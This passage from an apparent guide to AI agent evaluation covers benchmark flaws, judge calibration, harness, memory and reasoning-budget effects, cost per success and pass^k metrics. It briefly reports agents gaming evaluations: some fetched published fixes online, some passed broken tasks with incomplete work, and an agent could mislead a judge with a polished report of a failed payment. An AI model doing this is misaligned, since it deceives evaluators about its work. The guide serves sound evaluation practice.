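- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

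Low-coverage tests inflate scores, while the other flaws mostly lower them. The two reviews differed most on this flaw. It was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. An audit that starts from failed attempts may well miss low coverage, because a test that checks too little produces few failures. The engineers' judgements overlapped with those of the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases across the categories that review flagged.

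The two counts are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a view from the task, its tests and its reference solution. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither count includes any flaws in the other 445.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count, so the model must have passed some broken ones. It could have submitted an incomplete solution that passed, guessed an unstated detail, or seen the original code during training.

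The shop could easily make the same mistakes. If its grader accepts only "defective" as the reason for a refund, an agent that enters "leaking" will fail. The team should either list the permitted reasons in the agent's instructions or stop checking that field.

### CORE-Bench and a grader that was too exact

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to reproduce particular results. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after grading corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that changing the harness raised the score from 42% to 78% and correcting the grading added the remaining 17 points, about a third of the improvement.

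The developers had meant the grader to accept a range of answers. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and calculated the range from the spread of the results. But some code gave exactly the same number each time, so the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, it required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on a reasonable reading. The developers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online.

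The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was created, so grading errors were hard to notice among the many real failures. As agents improved, these errors made up a growing share of the remaining failures. A team should therefore examine its failed trials more closely as its agent gets better.

*CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists an automatic score of 77.78% for this agent beside the 95.5% from manual checking. It lists only automatic scores for the others, including 62.22% for Sonnet 4.5 with the same harness, so comparing 95.5% with 62.22% would mix two grading methods. Regrading only failed trials can't lower a score, so a team that wants an unbiased correction also has to review some of the passed trials.

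### Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would reject

Passing a test suite is a lower standard than being ready to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference for SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer decides whether to merge. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

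The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, but accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as a baseline, dividing each model's acceptance rate by it to account for the reviewers' inconsistency. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass automatic grading, even allowing for inconsistent reviews. The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviews lower acceptance rates by the same proportion for human and AI patches, which may not be true.

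The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the bug or broke other code. In those cases, the tests lacked outcome validity. They rejected other patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to catch those problems, so a score of 60% does not mean that a project could merge 60% of the patches.

METR does not conclude that the agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Later models may do better.

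METR also looked for the opposite error, where tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues from three projects, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not they had done so, and it looked among tasks that a model often failed.

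### Grading the result or the path

A grader can assess only what the agent produced, or also the steps it took. Anthropic generally advises grading what the agent produced. It warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Such a check fails any agent that takes another valid route.

Mullen and Gunderman (2026) appear to disagree in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, part of Google's guidance for developers. They recommend tests that check intermediate steps. In their sample test, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, and the agent fails unless its tool calls include a web search.

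Anthropic accepts some checks on the path an agent takes, as do Mullen and Gunderman, and they differ mainly in how much they emphasise those checks. In Anthropic's own sketch of a refund task, the agent must call the tool that verifies identity. Mullen and Gunderman advise against requiring a rigid sequence of steps for complex tasks, where they prefer looser checks on the outcome, such as a model judge.

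Their purposes also differ. Mullen and Gunderman want developers to understand why a total score has changed. Checking whether the agent asks about an unclear request, or runs the tests before it declares a job finished, can locate a problem when the total only suggests that one exists. Developers can use such a check for diagnosis without making the trial's pass or fail result depend on it.

A rule about the steps an agent takes belongs in the pass criteria if breaking it would be wrong even when the final result is correct. Even if the refunds table ends up correct, an agent that skips the identity check would also pay an impostor, and one that reads other customers' orders creates a privacy problem. But the agent can open the policy before or after the customer's order, so the pass criteria don't need to specify which comes first.

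The shop can write the first rule as "an identity check must succeed before any payment" and allow the other steps in any order. It should also put this rule in the agent's instructions, or the task will be underspecified.

The weather test is harder to classify. An agent that answers from memory could be right only by luck, so there is good reason to require a live source. But the sample code accepts only one tool, so an agent that consulted a weather service some other way would fail even though it had done what the developers wanted. A fairer test would check whether the answer came from any current source.

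Some evaluators grade every step taken by agents that operate a computer through its screen. OSWorld's graders check only the final state of the machine, while *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses a model judge to decide which subgoal each step serves, whether the agent could achieve that subgoal at that point, and whether the step made progress. Grading each step can show where a trial went wrong and provide a basis for partial credit. It also requires many more correct judgements, since a trial can run to hundreds of steps.

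### Calibrating a model judge

Before relying on its model judge, the shop has to compare it with people. Suppose that refund clerks label 100 trials and the judge then grades the same ones. These figures are illustrative:

| | Clerks: pass | Clerks: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 54 | 8 |
| Judge: fail | 6 | 32 |

The judge and the clerks agree on 86 trials, or 86%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judge passes 62% of the trials and the clerks pass 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "pass" 0.62 × 0.60 = 37.2% of the time and both would say "fail" 0.38 × 0.40 = 15.2% of the time, for a total of 52.4%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieves:

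(0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences differ. The judge passes 54 of the 60 good trials, or 90%, and 8 of the 40 bad ones, or 20%. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the second rate matters more, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use while a false fail only leads to a retry. That understates the harm of false fails, which can lead developers to repair something that works. But for an agent that pays out money, false passes are more dangerous.

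The two rates also allow the team to correct the judge's overall score. Suppose that the judge passes 55% of a new batch, and call the true pass rate θ. The judge should pass 90% of the good trials and 20% of the bad ones, so

0.55 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and researchers have long used it for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of mistake. In the original 100 trials, the judge's mistakes nearly cancelled out, so its pass rate of 62% was close to the true 60%. A team that checked only that total would have thought the judge needed no correction. But the new batch contains more failures, so there are more chances for false passes.

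The corrected figure depends on the clerks' labels being right and on the judge failing good trials and passing bad ones at the same rates in the new batch as in the old one, though the share of good trials may change. A new version of the agent could violate the second assumption by writing more persuasive replies.

The calculation also leaves out sampling error. The 90% comes from only 60 trials and the 20% from only 40. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of new trials, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60% for the true pass rate, because those two rates are uncertain. A finite batch widens the interval further.

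The clerks could have got about the same precision by labelling 100 trials from the new batch and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar when seven models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For the same number of human labels, none of the corrected judges gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a calibrated judge did better. The shop's judge saves work only if the team can reuse the calibration on later batches or if the judge becomes more accurate.

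Reusing a calibration is riskier when the team compares two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by subtracting its rate of false passes from its rate of correct passes. The shop's judge has a quality of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Fiedler tested two judges on answers to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Applying one model's calibration to both on those questions produced a confident result that wrongly put the weaker model ahead.

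Fiedler's example uses exam answers and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens with agents. It could plausibly happen with them too, since two agents may describe their work in very different styles. The clerks should label some trials from each agent before the team trusts a small difference between the agents. They should also use trials that weren't used to write the rubric, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

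The correction applies only to the total. It does not show which new trials the judge got wrong, so it does not help decide whether a particular customer should have received her money.

### How accurate judges are on long transcripts

People provide the standard for these comparisons, but they disagree with each other in about one case in ten. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), two experts gave the same verdict on 89.3% of a sample of web-browsing trials. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports average agreement of 88.4% between people who labelled 931 trials of agents on phones. In both cases, the annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label. A model judge that agreed with a single annotator more often than the annotators agreed with each other would be doing about as well as another person.

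Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trials from five benchmarks, had experts label each one, and tested twelve model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. The rule-based graders were right 83.8% of the time when they passed a trial, but their rigid checks passed only 55.9% of the successful trials. GPT-4o, the best model judge, passed 83.1% of the successful trials, but only 69.8% of the trials it passed had succeeded.

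The judges were much worse at identifying unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. When GPT-4o mini reported such an action, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. More information did not reliably help. GPT-4o mini was slightly less precise about success when it had both a screenshot and a text description of the final page than when it had the screenshot alone.

These judges date from early 2025, and later studies report better agreement. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored individual turns of a transcript with a rubric written for each task. Its agreement with the average scores of human experts reached a kappa of 0.85, measured on 50 turns with four scores each. Grading single turns may be easier than deciding whether a whole trial succeeded.

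A stronger model may not be the only reason for the improvement. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used the older GPT-4.1 as a judge, gave it notes listing the subgoals of each task, and took the majority verdict from several runs. These verdicts agreed with a human rater at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. The studies used different tasks, so comparing them cannot establish how much the notes contributed. Still, writing down what success requires takes little work, and the shop already has most of that information from its reference solutions.

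An agent can also mislead judges with its account of its own work, such as a polished confirmation of a payment that failed. Quinn and colleagues tested this with τ-bench transcripts, using a small seven-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge. With a general rubric, the judge passed 17.3% of the trials the agent had failed.

The researchers then had a model revise the rubric repeatedly, using trials with known outcomes to find wrong verdicts. On new trials, the revised rubric reduced false passes to 11.5%. That is a reduction of about a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. The difference is only three trials, too few to rule out chance. The method is reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence that it works.

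Other biases appear when a judge compares two transcripts. It may prefer the one it reads first, but a team can reduce this bias by showing each pair in both orders. It may also favour text from its own model, and using a judge from another developer can reduce that. It may prefer the longer transcript too, even if the extra steps achieved nothing. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes two more mistakes that a judge can make when grading agents. It may not notice that the agent called a tool that doesn't exist, or that the agent passed the wrong value to a real one.

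A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which agreement rates do not reveal. *Counsel* (2026) therefore collects human assessments of judges' comments on individual steps in customer-support and coding tasks, including whether the judges located the error correctly. When the shop's clerks label trials, they can also read and assess the judge's explanation after recording their own verdict.

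*BabelJudge* also describes a test that needs no new human labels. The researchers take a correct transcript, damage it in a known way and see whether the judge prefers the original. The shop could copy the transcript of a successful kettle refund and change the amount in the payment call from $48 to $480, without changing the reply to the customer. If the judge passes the altered copy, the team should use code to check amounts, since code can read the figure from the refunds table.

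## Fixing the harness, the hardware and the reasoning budget

Two teams can give the same model the same 40 tasks, use the same graders and still report different pass rates. One team's harness may keep the agent's earlier reasoning while the other's deletes it, or one team may stop each trial after five minutes while the other allows an hour. A score therefore measures the model, harness, machine and budget together. If the shop's developers switch to a cheaper model and double the time limit in the same week, a higher pass rate won't show that the cheaper model is better.

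They should change one thing at a time, hold the rest constant and save these details with every result:

| Part of the set-up | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the company serving it | The provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name |
| Agent harness | Version, prompts, tools and what it keeps of earlier steps | The agent loses what it has worked out |
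| Reasoning | The setting and the tokens the model used | A higher setting changes nothing |
| Limits | Tokens per response and per trial, steps, time, attempts | A limit ends a trial that was going well |
| Machine | Memory and processors, both guaranteed and maximum | A brief spike in memory use ends the trial |
| Network | Sites and services the agent can reach | The agent downloads the answer |
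| Test software | Versions of the tasks and graders, share of trials graded | An ungraded trial counts as a failure |

The settings a team requests may differ from the ones it gets. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which describes HAL, a public ranking of agents on nine benchmarks, reports that some providers swap the model behind the same address without notice. Epoch AI ran the open model GPT-OSS 120B through several providers and found that one route dropped the reasoning setting, so low, medium and high effort performed the same. Other providers returned rate-limit errors or cut answers short. A harness that counts every such error as a wrong answer will understate the model's ability.

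### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much the machine running a coding benchmark affects agents' scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs its tasks in containers, isolated environments that share a computer's memory and processors. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

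The discrepancy came from the way Anthropic's cluster enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container in advance and shuts the container down if it exceeds a kill limit. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a container with a specification of 2 GB of memory, for example, would get 2 GB and be shut down if it briefly needed slightly more. The leaderboard used a different provider, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

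Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the specification and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate showed no clear gain up to three times the specification, because most of the trials that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no cap, it rose by almost 4 points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, fewer crashes would explain less than half of that rise. The total gain from the strictest setting to no cap was 6 points, too large to attribute to chance.

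With more memory, agents could use methods that had been impossible before. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large set of Python packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library and need far less. Tight limits therefore favour economical agents, and raising them shifts the advantage to agents that make good use of heavy tools. Either ability is reasonable to test, but a team should know which one its limits favour.

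The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its other models but varied in size. It did not test other companies' models rigorously.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed allocation and the kill limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to absorb brief spikes in resource use, but narrow enough that scores at the two ends differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specification met that standard. The standard is easier to meet with a small suite, because noise can hide a large difference when there are few trials. Even on Terminal-Bench, scores across the moderate settings varied by nearly 2 points. Anthropic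 advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

Memory probably matters little for the shop, whose agent mostly queries a database and calls a payment tool. Slow responses could matter more if trials have a time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, although it did not measure the effect. The shop could run its suite at different times and on different days, and report trials ended by server faults separately from the agent's own failures.

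### A clean start for every trial

A trial can also change the conditions for the next one. Suppose the agent correctly refunds the kettle and nobody resets the test database. When the next trial starts, the refunds table already contains the $48 payment that the grader checks for. A grader that checks only the table would pass an agent that did nothing, and it would fail one that issued the refund because the table would then contain two payments.

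In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) avoided this kind of problem by running every trial in its own container. The shop needs a fresh copy of the database, an empty agent memory and a reset clock for each trial. A new container won't reset anything outside it, such as a test account with the payment company, so the team has to reset that separately. Trials that run at the same time also shouldn't share an order.

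The grader needs its own copy of the environment too. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the environment that the agent has just used. The environment adds the grader's actions to the agent's list of actions, which HAL stored as a record of what the agent did. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, yet the record listed the complete reference solution as the agent's work.

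### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to explore each one, work out its goal and plan moves. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version that the model continues from.

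| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score, cost | Provider Adapter: score, cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs that used different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. With the reasoning setting held equal, the difference between harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

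OpenAI cited the 99.9% figure when it launched Astra and described the benchmark as saturated. It had already explained its objection to the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argues that because it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning, a test that removes that reasoning is a poor measure of how they perform in use.

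ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it, and it considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare providers. It now publishes both Standard and Provider Adapter results, labelled separately, because the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

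Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of the score. A buyer who will run Astra with retained reasoning should care more about the 99.9%, while someone ranking models under a common interface should use the 62.7%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own interface, but its experiment with Sol is a good reason not to treat a shared harness as neutral. A harness that leaves out a feature can lower one model's score much more than another's if only one of them depends on that feature.

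Comparing scores from the two harnesses is a mistake under either reading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable to the 99.9% either, because OpenAI measured it on the public games and ARC Prize measured Astra's score on a different set.

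### When a new harness makes little difference

Published comparisons often show large harness effects. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The new harness on CORE-Bench made an even larger difference. But most comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, so some of the difference may be random variation between runs.

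Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to provide the missing control. The agents had no network access except to the model, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in most trials. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged rerun changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed the result on 13%, while switching the model changed it on 26%. No harness was consistently best across the seven models.

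Some combinations of model and harness were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause was the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 trials ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials, although that gain could be due to chance.

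These small differences are compatible with the huge one on ARC-AGI-3. In a coding task, the agent can recover much of its progress by rereading the files it has edited. In an unfamiliar game, what the agent has learned about the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes. The shop's agent is probably in between, because it can look up an order again but may lose track of a promise it was about to make.

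Sometimes a harness appears worse only because of how it interacts with the grader. In HAL's results for τ-bench's airline tasks, a general-purpose harness called Generalist trailed one written for customer service by 13 points on tasks that involved the database. Liu found that the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, so only 51% of its trials were graded, compared with 98% for the other harness. HAL recorded the ungraded trials as failures. Grading them raised the Generalist's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

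Most of the correction came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged, the weakness Zhu and colleagues found in the same benchmark. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers confirmed the grading problem and now mark the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. The shop can catch such errors by reporting the number of graded trials beside every pass rate.

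### Accuracy at different reasoning budgets

The effect of a larger reasoning budget on accuracy depends on how large the budget already is. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 33.3% of questions from the FRAMES benchmark correctly with a requested budget of 100 tokens, 48.7% with 500, 55.1% with 1,000 and 54.7% with 10,000. An evaluator who tested only at 100 tokens would have badly underestimated the model, and one who tested only at 10,000 would not have known that 1,000 tokens gave about the same accuracy.

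When the output limit is low, a model may fail only because it runs out of room to answer. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse. The model used only 2.9 more tokens on average, because it rarely needed the extra room.

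*ReasonLab* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that turning reasoning on added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. Then increasing the budget eightfold, to 8,192 tokens, added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four model families. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so a team has to record the number of tokens a model used as well as the limit.

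On harder tasks, extra computation can keep improving scores for much longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per trial instead of the usual 64,000. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench kept rising well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between generations.

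Those gains came from longer reasoning combined with compaction and up to 999 submitted answers per trial. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and stopped at the first success. That works for a problem with a reliable checker, but the shop can't let its agent keep sending payments until one is correct.

The benefit of more reasoning effort also varies between models. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran 161 agent tasks three times each and counted the tasks that a model passed every time. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8% at low effort, 61.5% at medium and 60.2% at high, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3%, 34.2% and 55.9%. A team that tested both at medium effort would see a 27-point lead for GPT-5.4, but at high effort the gap was only 4 points.

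More reasoning doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21. They write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count doesn't support this because it includes ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect accuracy to stay the same or fall in somewhat more than half the combinations by chance, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence of harm. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, so we can't infer much about larger budgets.

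Better evidence that longer reasoning can do harm comes from tasks designed to produce that effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes such tasks, on which some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The same models remained highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so an evaluator who used only those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

The harness can also change how scores vary with reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning, then climbed to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects one model's results at different reasoning levels, which is more informative than a single point. The shop can likewise run its suite at two or three settings and plot the pass rate against the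 tokens used.

### The cost of a success

Suppose the shop tries two reasoning settings, with these illustrative results. The lower one completes 70% of tasks at an average cost of $0.40 per task, and the higher one completes 76% at $1.20. Dividing the cost per task by the success rate gives the cost per success:

- lower setting: $0.40 / 0.70 ≈ $0.57
- higher setting: $1.20 / 0.76 ≈ $1.58

The cost of each additional success is much higher:

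($1.20 − $0.40) / (0.76 − 0.70) ≈ $13.33

At the higher setting, the shop would spend $80 more per 100 requests and complete six more of them. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a failure saves more than $13.33. If a failed request takes a clerk only a few minutes to handle, the lower setting is probably the better choice. If failures include payments of $480 instead of $48, the higher setting could save more than it costs, but only if it prevents those mistakes.

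The calculation also assumes that the six-point gain is real. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) examined the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost on seven HAL benchmarks. In 27 of 35 steps from one option to the next more expensive one, the data were not enough to show that accuracy had improved.

Cost figures need checking too. Kapoor and colleagues report spending about $40,000 on 21,730 trials, or roughly $1.84 per trial. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later added up HAL's figures for 242 runs and got about $46,000, which it describes as consistent with the earlier total because HAL had added runs in the meantime. Both totals rely on HAL's own accounting, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

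Liu found that HAL's software logged some model calls twice, once in a wrapper and once in the provider's software, and added both. This exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. Across the 133 runs with usable data, reported costs were 36.5% too high. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error but had not recalculated the costs by 3 November 2026. If the same overstatement applied to the whole $40,000, the true total would be about $29,000, though Liu's audit did not cover every benchmark.

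Uneven errors like this can distort comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 cost $171 in one harness and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another, though their accuracy differed by only two points. Princeton University's *HAL* shows that the cheaper combination scored higher. Liu did not audit that benchmark. If HAL had doubled only the larger figure by mistake, correcting it would lower the cost ratio from about 9 to 4.6. If it had doubled only the smaller one, the ratio would rise to 18. The model and the harness also both differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the harness, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest.

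HAL's costs also leave out discounts for cached input, according to its page for *TAU-bench Airline*. An agent sends much of the same conversation to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In Liu and Han's coding trials, nearly all input tokens qualified for this discount, and one provider charged 3.3% of the normal price for them. For one model, even with cached input priced correctly, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in passes.

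The shop can check its figures by running the suite on a separate account and comparing the logged cost with the provider's bill. If the logged cost is twice the bill, the software is probably counting each call twice.

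## Deciding how many runs are enough

A run is one trial of every task in the suite, and its score is partly luck. If the shop's agent passes 30 of its 40 tasks today, it may pass 27 or 33 tomorrow with nothing changed. The team has to know how much the score varies by chance before it can tell whether a new version is better.

### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same output.

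In practice it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests arrive at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference decides which one the software picks. The tools, the machine and, in the shop's tests, the model that plays the customer also add variation.

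In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran three open models in two agent harnesses, both at temperature 0 and at the temperature each model's developers recommend. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations produced 60,000 transcripts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0 did not narrow the spread for any of the six pairs of model and harness.

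Two of their transcripts show how a small difference can grow. The task was to add a method to a part of the web framework Django, and the model, Qwen3-32B, ran at temperature 0. Its first 93 tokens were identical in both trials, but it then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first trial, the agent searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. One pair isn't enough to prove that the wording decided the result, since the trials could have diverged at many later points. But an agent's early choices determine which tool results it sees, and those results shape what it does next.

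Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs, so tests at temperature 0 may not reflect its performance at the setting a team deploys. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness.

### Passing at least once and passing every time

Two measures describe what happens over several trials. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, then over *k* trials:

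- pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the probability that at least one trial succeeds
- pass^k = *p*ᵏ, the probability that all of them succeed

The value for a suite is the average over its tasks. With one trial, both measures equal the ordinary pass rate.

Pass@k suits a product that can make several attempts and keep a good one. A coding agent, for example, might write five patches and submit the one that passes the project's tests. This only works if something can recognise the good attempt. Pass@k is of little use to the shop, which can't retry its payments. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same good service every time. Since each customer gets one trial, the ordinary pass rate still estimates the share of customers the agent serves correctly. Pass^3 adds an estimate of the chance that three customers with the same problem would all get the right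 result.

The team doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from its trials. Suppose the agent passes *c* of *m* trials at a task, and write C(*m*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *m*. The estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

If the agent passes four of five trials, four of the ten possible sets of three trials contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% pass rate would give 51%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

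A larger error comes from averaging over tasks before taking the power. Suppose that the shop's agent always passes 20 of its 40 tasks and passes each of the other 20 half the time (these figures are illustrative). Its mean pass rate is 75%, and cubing that gives 42%. The correct calculation cubes each task's rate first:

pass^3 = ½ × 1³ + ½ × 0.5³ ≈ 56%

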